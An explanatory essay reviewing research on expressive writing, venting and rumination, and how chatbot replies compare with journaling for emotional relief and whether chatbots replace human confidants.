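Suppose a woman writes about a quarrel with her sister three days in a row. On Monday she mostly vents, on Tuesday she names what she feels, and on Wednesday she gives a new account of the quarrel. A word-counting program would treat the "because" in Monday's entry the same as the one in Wednesday's, even though Monday's introduces a judgment she already held about her sister and Wednesday's introduces something she hadn't considered on Monday.

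Nobody can tell from the sentences alone whether any of these mechanisms worked. Wednesday's explanation may even be wrong, because her sister might have been angry about money.

### Venting, rumination and processing

Venting means letting out a strong feeling without trying to understand it. Rumination means going over the same distress repeatedly without reaching a new understanding or a decision. If a woman writes one angry journal entry about a quarrel, she is venting. If she writes much the same entry every night for a month, she is ruminating. The first entry can also be the start of emotional processing if her view of the quarrel changes in later entries.

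Venting may well bring relief. In *Examining Input Modalities and Visual Feedback Designs in Mobile Expressive Writing*, Norihama, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked people in Japan to describe their daily stresses in a messaging app and rate how their stress had changed. In two field studies with 28 and 36 people, participants reported feeling less stressed. But the studies compared different ways of using the app, such as typing and voice messages, and had no group that didn't use it. The ratings also didn't measure whether the same problem still hurt a month later.

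Writing can itself start people ruminating. *State and Trait Rumination Effects on Overt Attention to Reminders of Errors* describes an experiment that adapted the expressive-writing method to induce rumination. Some students wrote about unresolved academic worries, while others described an ordinary day. The effect of writing probably depends on whether the writer makes progress, which may be difficult with an unresolved worry.

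Still, people may be more likely to ruminate if they only think. In *The Costs and Benefits of Writing, Talking, and Thinking*, Lyubomirsky, Sousa and Dickerhoof (2006) randomly assigned 60 students to spend 15 minutes a day for three consecutive days writing about their worst experience, talking about it into a tape recorder or thinking about it privately. Another 36 students did none of these. The table shows average scores four weeks later, adjusted for each group's starting scores.

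| Group | Life satisfaction (1–7) | Mental health (0–100) | Physical symptoms (1–6, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 4.81 | 75.98 | 1.31 |
| Talking into a recorder | 4.76 | 79.19 | 1.36 |
| Thinking | 4.25 | 70.67 | 1.54 |
| No task | 4.67 | 75.04 | 1.62 |

People who only thought about the experience were less satisfied with their lives and had poorer mental health than those who wrote or talked about it. Lyubomirsky and colleagues suggest that putting an experience into language gives it an order that private thought lacks. Talking to a recorder did about as well as writing, which fits that idea, because both require sentences and neither involves a reply.

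But except in physical symptoms, the writers were hardly better off than students given no task. So most of the gap between writers and thinkers seems to exist because thinking made things worse. Even that is uncertain, because the researchers used one-tailed tests, which consider only differences in the direction they expected. With the usual two-tailed test, chance would produce a gap in life satisfaction at least as large as the one between thinkers and writers about one time in 24, but one at least as large as that between thinkers and the no-task group about one time in 12.

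If the woman awake at one in the morning doesn't write, she will probably lie there thinking about the quarrel. So writing could be worthwhile for her even if it is no better than not thinking about the quarrel at all.

### When writing does harm

Writing about feelings may be a bad idea for people who are already searching hard for an explanation. In *Expressive writing can impede emotional recovery following marital separation* (2013), Sbarra and colleagues randomly assigned 90 recently separated adults to ordinary expressive writing, a new version that asked them to build a narrative, or unemotional writing as a control. The researchers expected the narrative version to help most.

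People who were actively searching for meaning in their separation did worse after either kind of expressive writing than after control writing, and the difference was still there up to nine months later. Among people who did the control writing, those searching for meaning had the least distress. The University of Arizona's *Post-Divorce Journaling May Hinder Healing for Some, UA Study Finds* describes those searching for meaning as "high ruminators", people who tended to brood over the separation in search of answers.

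That is a serious problem for the simplest version of the ordered-account theory, because these people were looking for the kind of understanding that is supposed to help. Perhaps they were already thinking about the separation a lot and needed a rest from it. A question like "Why did he stop loving me?" may also be impossible to answer by writing on one's own.

The result needs confirmation because it was unexpected, it concerns only some of the 90 participants, and the researchers couldn't randomly assign people to search for meaning. It doesn't show that everyone going through a divorce should avoid writing.

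Frattaroli also describes trials in which people with severe problems got worse. In one small trial, men in treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder made more visits to the doctor for illness after writing. In another, people with a negative body image got worse. Exposure therapy can help with post-traumatic stress, but a therapist sets the pace and notices when someone can't cope, while someone writing alone at home has to judge both for herself.

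Writing seems less helpful for happy events. In two further experiments, Lyubomirsky and colleagues asked students to write, talk or think about good experiences, and this time thinking was better for life satisfaction than writing or talking. Students who wrote about their happiest day, especially those who analysed it step by step, reported lower well-being than students who simply replayed it. Explaining an experience may weaken the emotion attached to it, which helps when the memory is painful but can make a happy one less enjoyable.

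These trials suggest a rough test for an ordinary diary. If the writer makes the same accusations in the fifth entry as in the first and feels no better between sessions, more of the same writing probably won't help.

### What a listener could change

A writer can do exposure on her own if she can bear to stay with the memory, and she can name her feelings alone if she knows the words for them. But a listener could help or hinder each mechanism, as the table shows for the woman and her quarrel.

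| Mechanism | How a listener might help | How a listener might hinder |
|---|---|---|
| Release from holding back | Hear the secret kindly, so that she no longer hides it from everyone | React with shock, or pass it on |
| Exposure | Encourage her to keep going when she wants to stop | Change the subject or comfort her too soon |
| Naming the feeling | Suggest a word she hadn't thought of | Insist on the wrong word |
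| Ordered account | Ask about a cause she has missed | Endorse her first version of events |
| Distance | Describe how the quarrel looks from outside | Take her side so completely that she never considers her sister's |
| Sense of control | Ask what she wants to do | Decide for her |

An ordered account and a distant view are probably the hardest to reach alone, because she has only her own memory and point of view. When she writes in her notebook on Monday that her sister is selfish, no one questions it. A listener could ask what sort of week her sister had been having, and she might then reach Wednesday's explanation a day or two sooner. But she might never reach it if the listener simply agreed that her sister is selfish.

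## What a chatbot's reply adds to writing

Anything a chatbot adds to writing has to come from its replies, or from the writer knowing that one is on the way. If the woman who quarrelled with her sister typed "I think she's right about me" into a chat window that never replied, and then typed another line, she would be keeping a journal.

Expecting a reply could change what people write. Someone might explain to a chatbot who her sister is, which she wouldn't bother to do in a notebook, or leave out the part that makes her look bad. Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, looked for such a change by comparing people's first messages to a chatbot with other people's journal entries on the same topics. The messages and entries were similar in length, mood and content. But most were only a sentence or two long, so a difference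 would be hard to detect.

### Comfort, interpretation, questions and advice

The chatbot might reply to her with comfort ("That sounds painful"), an interpretation ("She may be frightened about your mother as well as angry with you"), a question ("What had her week been like?") or advice ("Could you offer to take Sundays?"). A notebook can supply only a question, and only if it contains printed prompts.

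Research on human listeners suggests that comfort and interpretation have different effects. In the film experiment by Nils and Rimé, people were less upset on seeing the film again two days later if their listener had offered a more hopeful interpretation of it, even when the listener was deliberately detached. At the second viewing, people with detached listeners rated the film's impact at 5.30 out of 10 if they had been offered an interpretation and 7.02 if they had not. With sympathetic listeners, the ratings were 6.09 and 7.15.

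People may not notice which part of a conversation helped them. Participants with sympathetic listeners rated the conversation as somewhat more beneficial (4.51 against 3.96 on a seven-point scale), though the difference could be due to chance. The rating covered whether the conversation reduced their bad feelings and gave them a different perspective on the film, but sympathy did neither by the experiment's other measures.

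Nils and Rimé describe an earlier experiment by Lepore and colleagues (2004) in which people watched an upsetting film. Afterward, some talked alone, which is close to keeping a spoken journal. Others talked to a listener who agreed with them, others to a listener who challenged their view, and the rest didn't talk. Only those with the challenging listener recovered better than those who didn't talk. Nils and Rimé argue that retelling an event with the same interpretation sets off the same emotion again. If the woman tells the quarrel as a story about her selfish sister, she gets angry at her sister again, whether or not anyone is listening.

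They also think timing matters, because people who have just had a shock want comfort and aren't ready to change their minds. After a quarrel, a friend might offer sympathy that night and another view of it a few days later, while a chatbot usually offers both within seconds.

For *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 write about 9,000 replies to 2,991 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. Two other language models then scored the replies for comfort, reframing and endorsement of the person's own version of events. Each of three kinds of comfort, such as calling the person's feelings understandable, appeared in 80% to 93% of replies. Each of three kinds of reframing, such as suggesting another interpretation or explaining why the reaction was normal, appeared in 68% to 85%. The three kinds of endorsement were less common, each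 appearing in 19% to 40%.

How much the model comforted, endorsed and reframed depended on the role the researchers gave it. When they told it to reply as a close friend, it comforted and endorsed more but reframed less than it did without a role. When they told it to reply as a licensed therapist, it comforted and reframed more but endorsed less. Ordinary people rated the versions as about equally helpful. So someone who asks ChatGPT to "talk to me like a friend" may, without noticing, lose some of the challenge that helped in the film experiments. Chi and colleagues examined only the first reply to each post, and a longer conversation might go differently.

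The advice in a reply may matter more than the comfort. University of Manchester's *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support* (2026) describes five studies in which 1,233 people received messages about everyday upsets, such as missing a promotion. They were not told whether a person or a chatbot had written the messages. Adding or removing a sentence that acknowledged the person's feelings did not change how helpful the message was. Specific suggestions made people feel better, whether a person or a chatbot had written them. The researchers counted step-by-step ways to rethink a situation as suggestions, so part of this effect may come from interpreting the situation differently.

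### A minute of writing against five minutes of chat

Heffner and colleagues ran the best-known comparison between a chatbot and a journal. In the journal group, 193 American adults wrote for about a minute on each of 13 topics, including gratitude, guilt and a time when someone had hurt their feelings. In the chatbot group, 334 adults each had three conversations of four to six minutes, on topics chosen at random from almost the same list. After every entry or conversation, people rated their current happiness from 0 to 100.

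People were happier after chatting. The published test statistic implies an effect of roughly d = 0.5 on average happiness, and the difference was clear for nine of the twelve topics the groups shared. It was largest for the most upsetting ones. The researchers ranked the topics from 1 (gratitude, after which journal writers were happiest) to 12 (hurt feelings) and fitted a straight line that took account of age, gender, education and depression:

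chatbot's advantage = 1.69 × rank − 2.09

For gratitude this gives −0.4 points, which is practically nothing, and for hurt feelings it gives 18.2 points. The same model predicts that a woman of average age, education and depression score would rate her happiness at about 42 after writing about hurt feelings and about 60 after chatting about them, where 50 is neutral.

An 18-point difference is large, but the chatbot's reply may not account for all of it. The people who wrote had just spent a minute recalling a painful memory, while those who chatted had about five minutes for the initial distress to fade. A fair comparison would have given the writers five minutes as well. The researchers also recruited the two groups separately and don't describe assigning people to them at random. The chatbot group was older (45 on average, against 37) and had fewer women (43% against 62%). Statistical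 adjustment can account only for differences the researchers measured.

People also wrote far less than they would in the 20-minute sessions of the expressive-writing protocol. Entries averaged 12.1 words, excluding common words such as "the", so a full entry was perhaps 25 words long. Journaling looks worst when people rate it immediately after writing, because even full sessions tend to make people feel worse at first.

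The experiment's chatbot also differed somewhat from the one most people use. It ran on GPT-4, a model from 2023, with hidden instructions to be "empathic and therapeutic" and to get people to explore their emotions more deeply. So its replies probably contained more questions than an ordinary chatbot's, and the experiment can't separate the effect of those questions from the effect of the comfort.

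#### How the tone of the conversation changed

The researchers had GPT-4 rate the tone of every conversation from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive). The chatbot was more cheerful than the person in 90% of cases, but it followed the person's mood part of the way:

chatbot's tone = 3.90 + 0.59 × person's tone

If the woman's messages averaged a bleak 2, the chatbot's would average about 5.1, which is neutral. If hers averaged 8, the chatbot's would average about 8.6. So the chatbot was far more positive than miserable people but only slightly more positive than cheerful people.

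People's messages became more positive over the conversation when the topic was negative, and slightly less positive when the topic was positive. Each side's tone predicted the tone of the other's next message about equally well. People seem to have moved towards the chatbot's tone, especially when their own started out much more negative. But most people would probably have sounded less bleak anyway by their fourth message about a bad memory than in their first.

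### The prediction-error model

Heffner and colleagues suggest that people feel better when a conversation turns out more positive than they expected. In earlier experiments with gambling tasks, people's moment-to-moment happiness depended less on how much they won than on whether they won more than expected. The gap between what someone expects and what happens is called a prediction error.

To apply this idea to conversations, the researchers assumed that everyone starts out expecting a neutral tone, which is 5 on the scale. The error for the first message is its tone minus 5. After that, they assumed that people expect the tone of their own first message to continue, so the error for each later message is its tone minus that of the first. They then estimated how strongly each error predicted happiness:

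change in happiness = 2.20 × first error + 0.55 × average middle error + 0.97 × last error

Suppose the woman sends four messages about the quarrel.

| Message | Tone | Expected tone | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My sister says I leave Mum to everyone else, and I think she's right." | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| "I do love Mum. I just can't face the house." | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| "I suppose my sister can't face it either." | 5 | 3 | +2 |
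| "I could take Sundays. I'll ring her tomorrow." | 7 | 3 | +4 |

The two middle errors average 1.5, so the model predicts

(2.20 × −2) + (0.55 × 1.5) + (0.97 × 4) = −4.40 + 0.83 + 3.88 ≈ +0.3

She would end up about as happy as if she had said nothing emotional. If she had written only the first message, in a journal, the later terms would be zero and the prediction would be −4.4. On this account, the conversation raises the prediction by 4.7 points because it lets her send three more messages, each more hopeful than the first.

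The model fits part of the results. When the researchers simulated happiness ratings with it, the chatbot's advantage grew by 0.93 points with each step towards the more upsetting topics, compared with 1.44 points in the real data. The model also predicted the journal group's happiness moderately well (r = .47), although the researchers had fitted it only to the chatbot group. But its predictions for single conversations were typically off by about 23 points on the 100-point scale.

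Whether expectations have anything to do with it is much less certain. Nobody asked the participants what tone they expected, and a little algebra removes the expectations from the formula altogether. Writing out the errors and collecting the terms gives

change in happiness = 0.68 × first tone + 0.55 × average middle tone + 0.97 × last tone − 11

For the woman's messages, that is 2.04 + 2.48 + 6.79 − 11, or +0.3 again. The two formulas always give the same answer, so the one with prediction errors can't fit the data better than the one without. The second formula means only that people who write more positive messages, especially at the end, report being happier afterwards. The chatbot may have cheered them up, but people who already felt better may have written more cheerfully, or some may have been polite to an upbeat chatbot.

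### Fairer comparisons between chatting and writing

In *AI as your ally* (Hu, Chua and colleagues, 2025), 150 students in Singapore each spent equal time chatting and writing. They did the two tasks a week apart and in random order, so differences between people could not favour either one. In each task, they spent ten minutes describing a frustrating experience with another person, either to Snapchat's chatbot My AI or in a Word document, according to *When No One's Around to Listen*, an account from their university, SMU.

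Students were less angry, frustrated and afraid after chatting than after writing. There was no clear difference in sadness, stress, loneliness or how supported they felt. Dolan (2024), in *AI-assisted venting can boost psychological well-being, study suggests*, reports that there may have been little sadness to reduce because students mostly recalled events that had made them angry or upset.

This is better evidence than Heffner and colleagues' that a reply can bring relief, because the writers and the chatters had the same amount of time to calm down. But it covers only the first few minutes, so it doesn't show whether the experience still bothered the students a week later.

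Longer experiments have found less benefit. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) assigned 296 first-semester students to text a chatbot called Sam, text another new student or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. According to the university's account, UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), students were in a less negative mood after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal. But by the end, loneliness had fallen by only about 2% in both the chatbot and journal groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. It fell by about 9% among those who texted a fellow student.

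The result on loneliness is disappointing because the chatbot, Sam, was designed to be an ideal supportive friend, and the alternative was writing one sentence a day, which is barely a journal. If two weeks of talking to Sam reduced loneliness no more than that, the replies probably weren't giving lonely students what they lacked.

Ho, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, had 52 students talk to ChatGPT as a friend for at least five minutes each evening from Monday to Friday, and write a journal in another week. The students' mood, stress, anxiety, sleep and loneliness were much the same at the end of both weeks. Their self-esteem was slightly higher after journaling (2.72 versus 2.63 on a four-point scale).

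That one difference is weak evidence in favour of journaling. The researchers compared ten measures of well-being, and if the ten were independent, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one looking significant by chance. They also didn't measure self-esteem beforehand, so journaling may not have raised it. The lack of any benefit to mood from ChatGPT is more interesting, because Hu and Hartanto had also worked on the earlier experiment, at the same university. Unlike in that experiment, these students could discuss whatever they liked, so some may have chatted about everyday topics such as dinner and had no anger for the chatbot to reduce.

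#### When the writing task is a good one

The most demanding comparison was between a chatbot and a writing task with specific instructions. In *The Evaluation of Efficacy, Feasibility, and Technical Outcomes of a GPT-4o-based Chatbot*, Vowels and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 258 people to either a single session with Amanda, a chatbot for relationship problems, or a writing exercise in which they looked at a conflict in a new way. Both groups reported improvements in their relationship, the particular problem and their own well-being, and there were few differences between the groups two weeks later.

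The writers had instructions to reinterpret the conflict, which a good listener might also have helped them do. So written instructions may replace much of what the chatbot's replies would have added. But the trial had no group that did nothing, and people often sign up for a study about a relationship problem when the problem is at its worst, so some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway. With about 130 people in each group, the trial could also easily have missed a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which is larger than the average benefit of expressive writing.

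Wang, Siau and Zhang (2026), in *AI-driven mental health therapy*, compared journaling with sessions guided by either a human or an AI system. All three groups improved, but people in the guided sessions became clearer about what they felt, coped better, felt less stressed and were more willing to seek help in future than people who wrote in a journal. The human and the AI did about equally well on these measures, but the AI did the most to reduce the feeling that seeking help is shameful. The stress result conflicts with the Singapore students' results, possibly because the guided sessions aimed to teach people something, while My AI mostly let students vent.

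| Experiment | Writing task | Where the chatbot did better | Where there was little or no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heffner and colleagues | About a minute on each topic | Happiness straight afterwards, for nine topics | Happiness for three topics |
| Hu and colleagues, 2025 | Ten minutes, once | Anger, frustration and fear | Sadness, stress, loneliness, feeling supported |
| Li and colleagues | One sentence a day for two weeks | Mood after each session | Loneliness |
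| Ho and colleagues | Five minutes a day for five days | Nothing | Mood, stress, anxiety, loneliness |
| Vowels and colleagues | One exercise in reinterpreting a conflict | A few outcomes at most | Most outcomes, two weeks later |
| Wang and colleagues | Journaling | Emotional clarity, coping, stress, willingness to seek help | None of these outcomes |

A chatbot's reply can ease anger or fear within minutes. The evidence for longer-lasting effects is mixed, and none of these experiments used the full expressive-writing protocol. Even Ho and colleagues' students, who wrote on five days, had to write for only 25 minutes in total, compared with an hour in the standard protocol.

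### Journals that ask questions

In some journaling apps, an AI system chooses the opening question or asks a follow-up when the user stops writing. If questions provide most of the benefit of a chatbot's reply, these apps could offer that benefit while the user still interprets her own writing.

*Not All Nudges Land* (Mehjabin, Kautz and Nepal, 2026) studied MindScape, a journaling app that used data from students' phones to write its questions. If a student had been texting less than usual, for instance, it might ask about their friends. Twenty students at Dartmouth College used it for eight weeks, and the researchers analysed 369 entries from the first six.

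The type of question strongly affected what students wrote. They expressed an intention to change in 49.5% of entries responding to questions about setting a goal or making a plan for something specific, compared with 9.3% of entries responding to open-ended questions. The woman would likewise be likely to write a different page in her notebook in response to "What will you do about Sundays?" than to "How do you feel about your sister?"

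It is less clear that students then changed their behaviour. In 45.8% of cases, phone data showed improvement in the three days after an entry compared with the three days before. Random variation alone would produce improvement about half the time. Among entries that stated an intention, those followed by improvement were longer (typically 45 words, against 25.5) and used "I" and "me" more, but people who already mean to do something may have more to write about it. Mehjabin and colleagues treat these patterns as exploratory, and their study had no group that answered the same questions on paper.

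A trial with cancer survivors found much larger benefits, but it can't show how much the AI contributed. In *AI-Enhanced Versus Clinician-Guided Expressive Writing* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 120 people to usual care or to four weeks of expressive writing with help from either an AI system or a clinician. Compared with usual care, depression fell by d = 0.92 with the AI and 0.98 with the clinician, and anxiety fell by 0.59 and 0.66. The clinician was clearly better than the AI at reducing fear that the cancer would progress (d = 0.62).

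An effect of 0.92 is about six times the average for expressive writing. The guidance may have made the writing work far better than usual. But small trials often produce estimates that later shrink, as the early estimates for expressive writing did. Everyone in the two writing groups also knew they were getting something extra. The trial needed a fourth group that wrote for four weeks without help. If that group had improved by 0.8, the AI would have added very little.

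Such comparisons are scarce even though researchers are interested in these tools. *Scoping the Landscape of Large Language Model-based Affective Personal Informatics* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies of tools that use language models to help people record and reflect on their feelings, 25 of them published in 2025 and 13 in the first half of 2026. Most tested the tools on young people at universities, and only one used a GPT-5 model. Today's chatbots may well ask better questions than the ones in these studies, and older people may respond to them differently.

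People who journal can also use printed questions, and specific questions were associated with larger benefits in Frattaroli's analysis. A chatbot's advantage is that it can ask about something the person has just written. If someone writes that her sister "always does this", a chatbot can ask when it last happened, while a printed list may not include a suitable question.

### When the chatbot does the interpreting

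If people recover by working out a new account of what happened, a chatbot that gives them one might hinder their recovery. On Monday the woman wrote that her sister was selfish, and it took her until Wednesday, alone with a notebook, to see that her sister was exhausted. A chatbot could have suggested exhaustion in its first reply. She might have thought "That's probably true", felt better and closed the app without having worked it out herself, like a student who reads the answer at the back of the book and can't solve the problem the next day.

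Heffner and colleagues similarly worry that chatbots that steer people towards positive thoughts may distract them from working on the problem more deeply. To explain the small difference in self-esteem, Ho and colleagues suggest that their students reflected less with ChatGPT than with a journal, but they did not test this.

The film experiment is evidence on the other side. Nils and Rimé gave the listeners a script that supplied the new interpretation, so the participants did not have to come up with it themselves, and it still helped two days later. Apparently people can benefit from someone else's interpretation.

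However, the script included facts that participants may not have known. For example, listeners told them that the footage of mistreated animals had led to the closure of the markets, and that Thailand had toughened its laws on sex tourism. A chatbot's only information about the woman's sister is what the woman has typed, so "She may be exhausted" is a guess. In a case like hers, the suggestion may start the rethinking but leave most of it to her, because to find out whether it's right she has to remember the two trips to the hospital or phone her sister and ask.

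In Vowels and colleagues' trial, the writers had to reinterpret their conflict on their own, while the other group had a chatbot to help. If either approach were much better, the group using it should have benefited more. The trial found few differences in either direction, so it gives no strong reason to worry about ready-made interpretations or to seek them out.

None of these experiments compared a chatbot that only asks questions with one that also offers interpretations. A good test would have people write about the same quarrel for 20 minutes on three evenings, some in a notebook and some with each kind of chatbot. A month later, the researchers would ask them how much the quarrel still hurt. Until someone runs that test, the woman can easily get some of the benefit of both writing alone and using a chatbot by writing her own account first and showing it to the chatbot afterwards.

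### Believing that a human is replying

Comfort might work only if people believe that somebody means it. If so, "That sounds painful" should help less when the reader knows that a program wrote it.

In *Emotional support through AI*, Hu, Ho and colleagues (2026) had 279 people vent to a chatbot, which gave everyone similar replies. The researchers told some people that they were talking to a human and edited the replies to that group slightly to make this believable. Stress and loneliness fell, and feelings of support rose, by about the same amount in both groups.

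In the team's 2025 experiment, chatting had no advantage over writing for loneliness. The later experiment found that people felt less lonely after chatting than before, but it had no journal group. If venting in any form makes people feel a little less lonely for a few minutes, that would explain both results, and the chatbot's replies would have contributed nothing to the drop in loneliness.

Other experiments have had conflicting results on whether it matters if people think they are hearing from an AI. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which people revealed more about themselves and found the conversation more supportive if they believed the chatbot was a person. In the University of Manchester studies, many people correctly guessed that an AI had written their message, and it apparently helped them just as much.

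People expect less understanding from a machine, which may have two opposite effects that partly cancel out. They may be less ready to open up to it, but they may also be more impressed when it responds with empathy. Raveendhran and Foulk found in three of their studies that AI support was more empathetic than people expected, and that this surprise made the support seem more effective. A kind sentence may impress the woman more when it comes from a program than from a friend, because she expects kindness from him. If surprise is the explanation, the advantage could wear off as people get used to chatbots that sound kind.

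A label is also only a small part of the difference between a person and a chatbot. Someone who believes for ten minutes that a stranger is typing doesn't gain a friend who will check on them later in the week. So these experiments can show whether the same words work when people think a machine wrote them, but not whether a chatbot is as good as a human.

### Does the writing do all the good?

A sceptic could accept that people feel better after typing to a chatbot and still argue that the replies are decoration. The argument has three premises:

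1. Putting feelings into words helps, whether or not anybody answers.
2. People put their feelings into words as fully in a chat as in a journal.
3. The replies add nothing further.

Writing helps on average, but too little and too slowly to explain why someone feels calmer after ten minutes with a chatbot. A single writing session usually leaves people feeling worse at first, so the chat is providing something that writing alone doesn't usually provide that quickly.

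People probably also write less in a chat than in a journal. In Heffner and colleagues' experiment, conversations averaged just under four messages from each side. If people's later messages were as long as their first, they wrote about 50 words in five minutes, excluding common words, and spent the rest of the time reading and thinking. Someone who writes in a notebook for 20 minutes has far more chance to get past her first version of the quarrel.

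But a reply may keep people writing who would otherwise have stopped. According to UBC, students in the journal group were the least likely to continue their routine after the two weeks ended, while those who had used the chatbot were somewhat more likely to. A woman who would abandon a notebook after one angry paragraph might answer a chatbot's questions for half an hour. The writing could be what helps her, as the sceptic thinks, but she wouldn't have done it without the replies.

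Replies make a difference to how people feel straight after writing. The Singapore students put their frustrations into words in both sessions, but they were less angry and afraid when they got a reply. In the Manchester studies, changing the message people received changed how they felt, even though what they had written did not differ.

The sceptic may still be right that in many conversations the chatbot's reply adds little lasting benefit. A well-designed writing exercise did about as well as Amanda two weeks later, and five evenings with ChatGPT had no measurable benefit over writing in a Word document. But in the film experiments, a listener who offered another way to see the film helped people recover, while talking alone or to someone who merely agreed didn't. If a chatbot's reply still matters to the woman a month from now, it will probably be because it made her think differently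 about her sister, rather than because it offered sympathy she could have got from almost anyone.

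## Whether chatbots replace other people

Suppose the woman who quarrelled with her sister types to a chatbot at one in the morning. If she would otherwise have told her friend the next day, and now doesn't, the chatbot has substituted for him. If she still tells him as much as she would have, the chatbot has added to his help. If its reply persuades her to phone him or see a therapist when she would otherwise have told nobody, it has led her to human help.

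All of these compare what she did with what she would have done without a chatbot. Nobody can observe what she would have done, so researchers have to estimate it from other people's behavior.

| Relation | Help from people, compared with having no chatbot | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Less | People randomly assigned a chatbot confide in others less, or users who lose theirs confide in others more |
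| Addition | About the same | No difference in such a trial, if it is large enough to detect one |
| Referral | More | People randomly assigned a chatbot contact friends or clinicians more |

Reliance means coming to need a chatbot for support, or using it where one would otherwise have turned to people, which is substitution. A person can come to need a chatbot without substituting it for people. For example, someone might see her friends as often as before and still be miserable when ChatGPT is unavailable.

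Using a chatbot instead of talking to a person isn't always a loss. Someone whose only alternative is a brother who repeats everything to the family might be better off typing to a chatbot. A friend who has already heard about the same problem nine times this month may also welcome a break.

### Why one survey can't settle it

Allem and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24, of whom 34% had used a chatbot for support. These users talked more to friends and family than non-users did, which suggests that they didn't generally lack people to talk to. Chatbots could still have replaced some conversations they would otherwise have had with other people.

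Imagine that users confide in friends four times a month and non-users three times. Users may have more troubles to talk about, so without a chatbot they might have confided five times. Then

users − non-users = effect of the chatbot + difference that existed anyway

4 − 3 = (4 − 5) + (5 − 3)

A survey could show chatbot users confiding in other people once more a month than non-users do, even if the chatbot had replaced one in five of the users' conversations with people. This could happen if users already confided more often before they started using the chatbot. A survey taken at one moment measures only the current difference between the two groups, and many combinations of earlier difference and chatbot effect would produce the same result.

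Allem and colleagues also found that users were no more likely than non-users to seek professional help. This finding is also ambiguous, because people who use chatbots for support tend to be more distressed and so might be expected to seek treatment more often. Chatbots may be replacing some appointments, or price and waiting lists may be keeping users away from therapists, as they would have even without chatbots.

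In the survey of English secondary-school pupils, nearly all of those who used chatbots for mental health support were also getting other help. *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (Sandle, 2026) reports that use was markedly higher among marginalised and vulnerable pupils, and that AI seems to be supplementing conventional help. But a boy who used to talk to his mother every night, and now talks to her on Mondays and to ChatGPT on other nights, would count as having both, so the survey could miss cases where a chatbot has partly replaced a person.

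Verasight's *Most Americans who use AI chatbots for mental health have someone else* reports a September 2025 survey of 353 adults, who were asked whether they would have anyone to talk to if they could no longer use a chatbot. About 74% said yes; 53% had a strong network of friends and family, and 22% regularly saw a professional. Another 17% had nobody, and 8% said they didn't use a chatbot for mental health. Excluding that 8%, about 81% had someone else to talk to.

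Someone who had stopped confiding in her friends could still truthfully say that she had a strong network, because having friends to call doesn't mean calling them. For the 19% with nobody, a chatbot can't be replacing a current confidant, though it might make them less inclined to look for one.

### Twenty-eight days with ChatGPT

Shi and colleagues followed 981 American adults for 28 days, in a study run with OpenAI, to find out whether talking to a chatbot changes whom people want to confide in. Participants talked to ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. They also assigned some people to type and others to speak.

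On the first and last days, participants said whom they would choose for "venting/talking about personal issues". The options were a chatbot, a human online, a human in person and no preference, and participants could tick more than one. Unlike the team's earlier experiments, the question didn't specify a stranger, so people could think of a friend or partner.

Overall, the share choosing a chatbot rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The change depended heavily on what people had been talking about.

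| Assigned topic | Chose a chatbot, before and after | Change | Chose a human, before and after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% to 43.2% | +11.6 points | 82.6% to 72.3% | −10.3 points |
| Open-ended | 24.9% to 34.4% | +9.5 points | 80.5% to 75.1% | −5.4 points |
| Non-personal | 20.2% to 19.0% | −1.2 points | 83.1% to 81.6% | −1.5 points |

Every group in the study used a chatbot, but the non-personal group shows roughly the effect of using ChatGPT for a month without mentioning feelings. Compared with non-personal conversations, personal ones raised the preference for a chatbot by about 13 points and lowered the preference for a human by about 9. The open-ended group's smaller fall in preference for a human could be due to chance.

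Chatbots seem to become more appealing even when few conversations involve emotional support. Software classified 43.1% of conversations in the personal group as emotional support, compared with 9.6% in the open-ended group, where people used ChatGPT more as they would at home. Yet the preference for a chatbot rose almost as much in the open-ended group.

Shi and colleagues also found that the odds of later choosing a chatbot about doubled with each standard deviation increase in how often ChatGPT validated the user's feelings. People who described more problems were also more likely to choose one. These are correlations, and someone already warming to ChatGPT would probably tell it more and so receive more validation.

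#### How far to trust the shift

The groups already differed on day one, when 31.6% of the personal group would choose a chatbot, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. Random assignment would rarely produce a gap that large in groups of about 330. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled remained in the analysis, and different sorts of people may have dropped out of each group. The researchers still found the effect after adjusting for starting preferences. The personal group's preference for chatbots also rose further, whereas a group that starts high by luck tends to fall back.

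The bigger limitation is that the study measured what people said they would do, not whom they actually told about their next quarrel. Many people who say they would vent to ChatGPT may still tell their husbands first, because their husbands are in the room. Participants could also tick several boxes, so someone who newly ticked "chatbot" may have been adding an option rather than replacing a person. The fall in the share choosing a human is better evidence of substitution, but even in the personal group 72.3% said they would still choose one.

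Shi and colleagues argue in their essay on emotional dependence that these shifts could be self-reinforcing, since each good experience with a chatbot makes people more likely to choose one again. Twenty-eight days is too short to tell whether the preference keeps growing or levels off.

### Loneliness and dependence in the same trial

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, analysed the same 981 people for signs of harm. By the end of the month, participants were slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less, each by about 0.02 points (loneliness on a four-point scale, socialising on a scale from 0 to 5). The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the holidays, was responsible.

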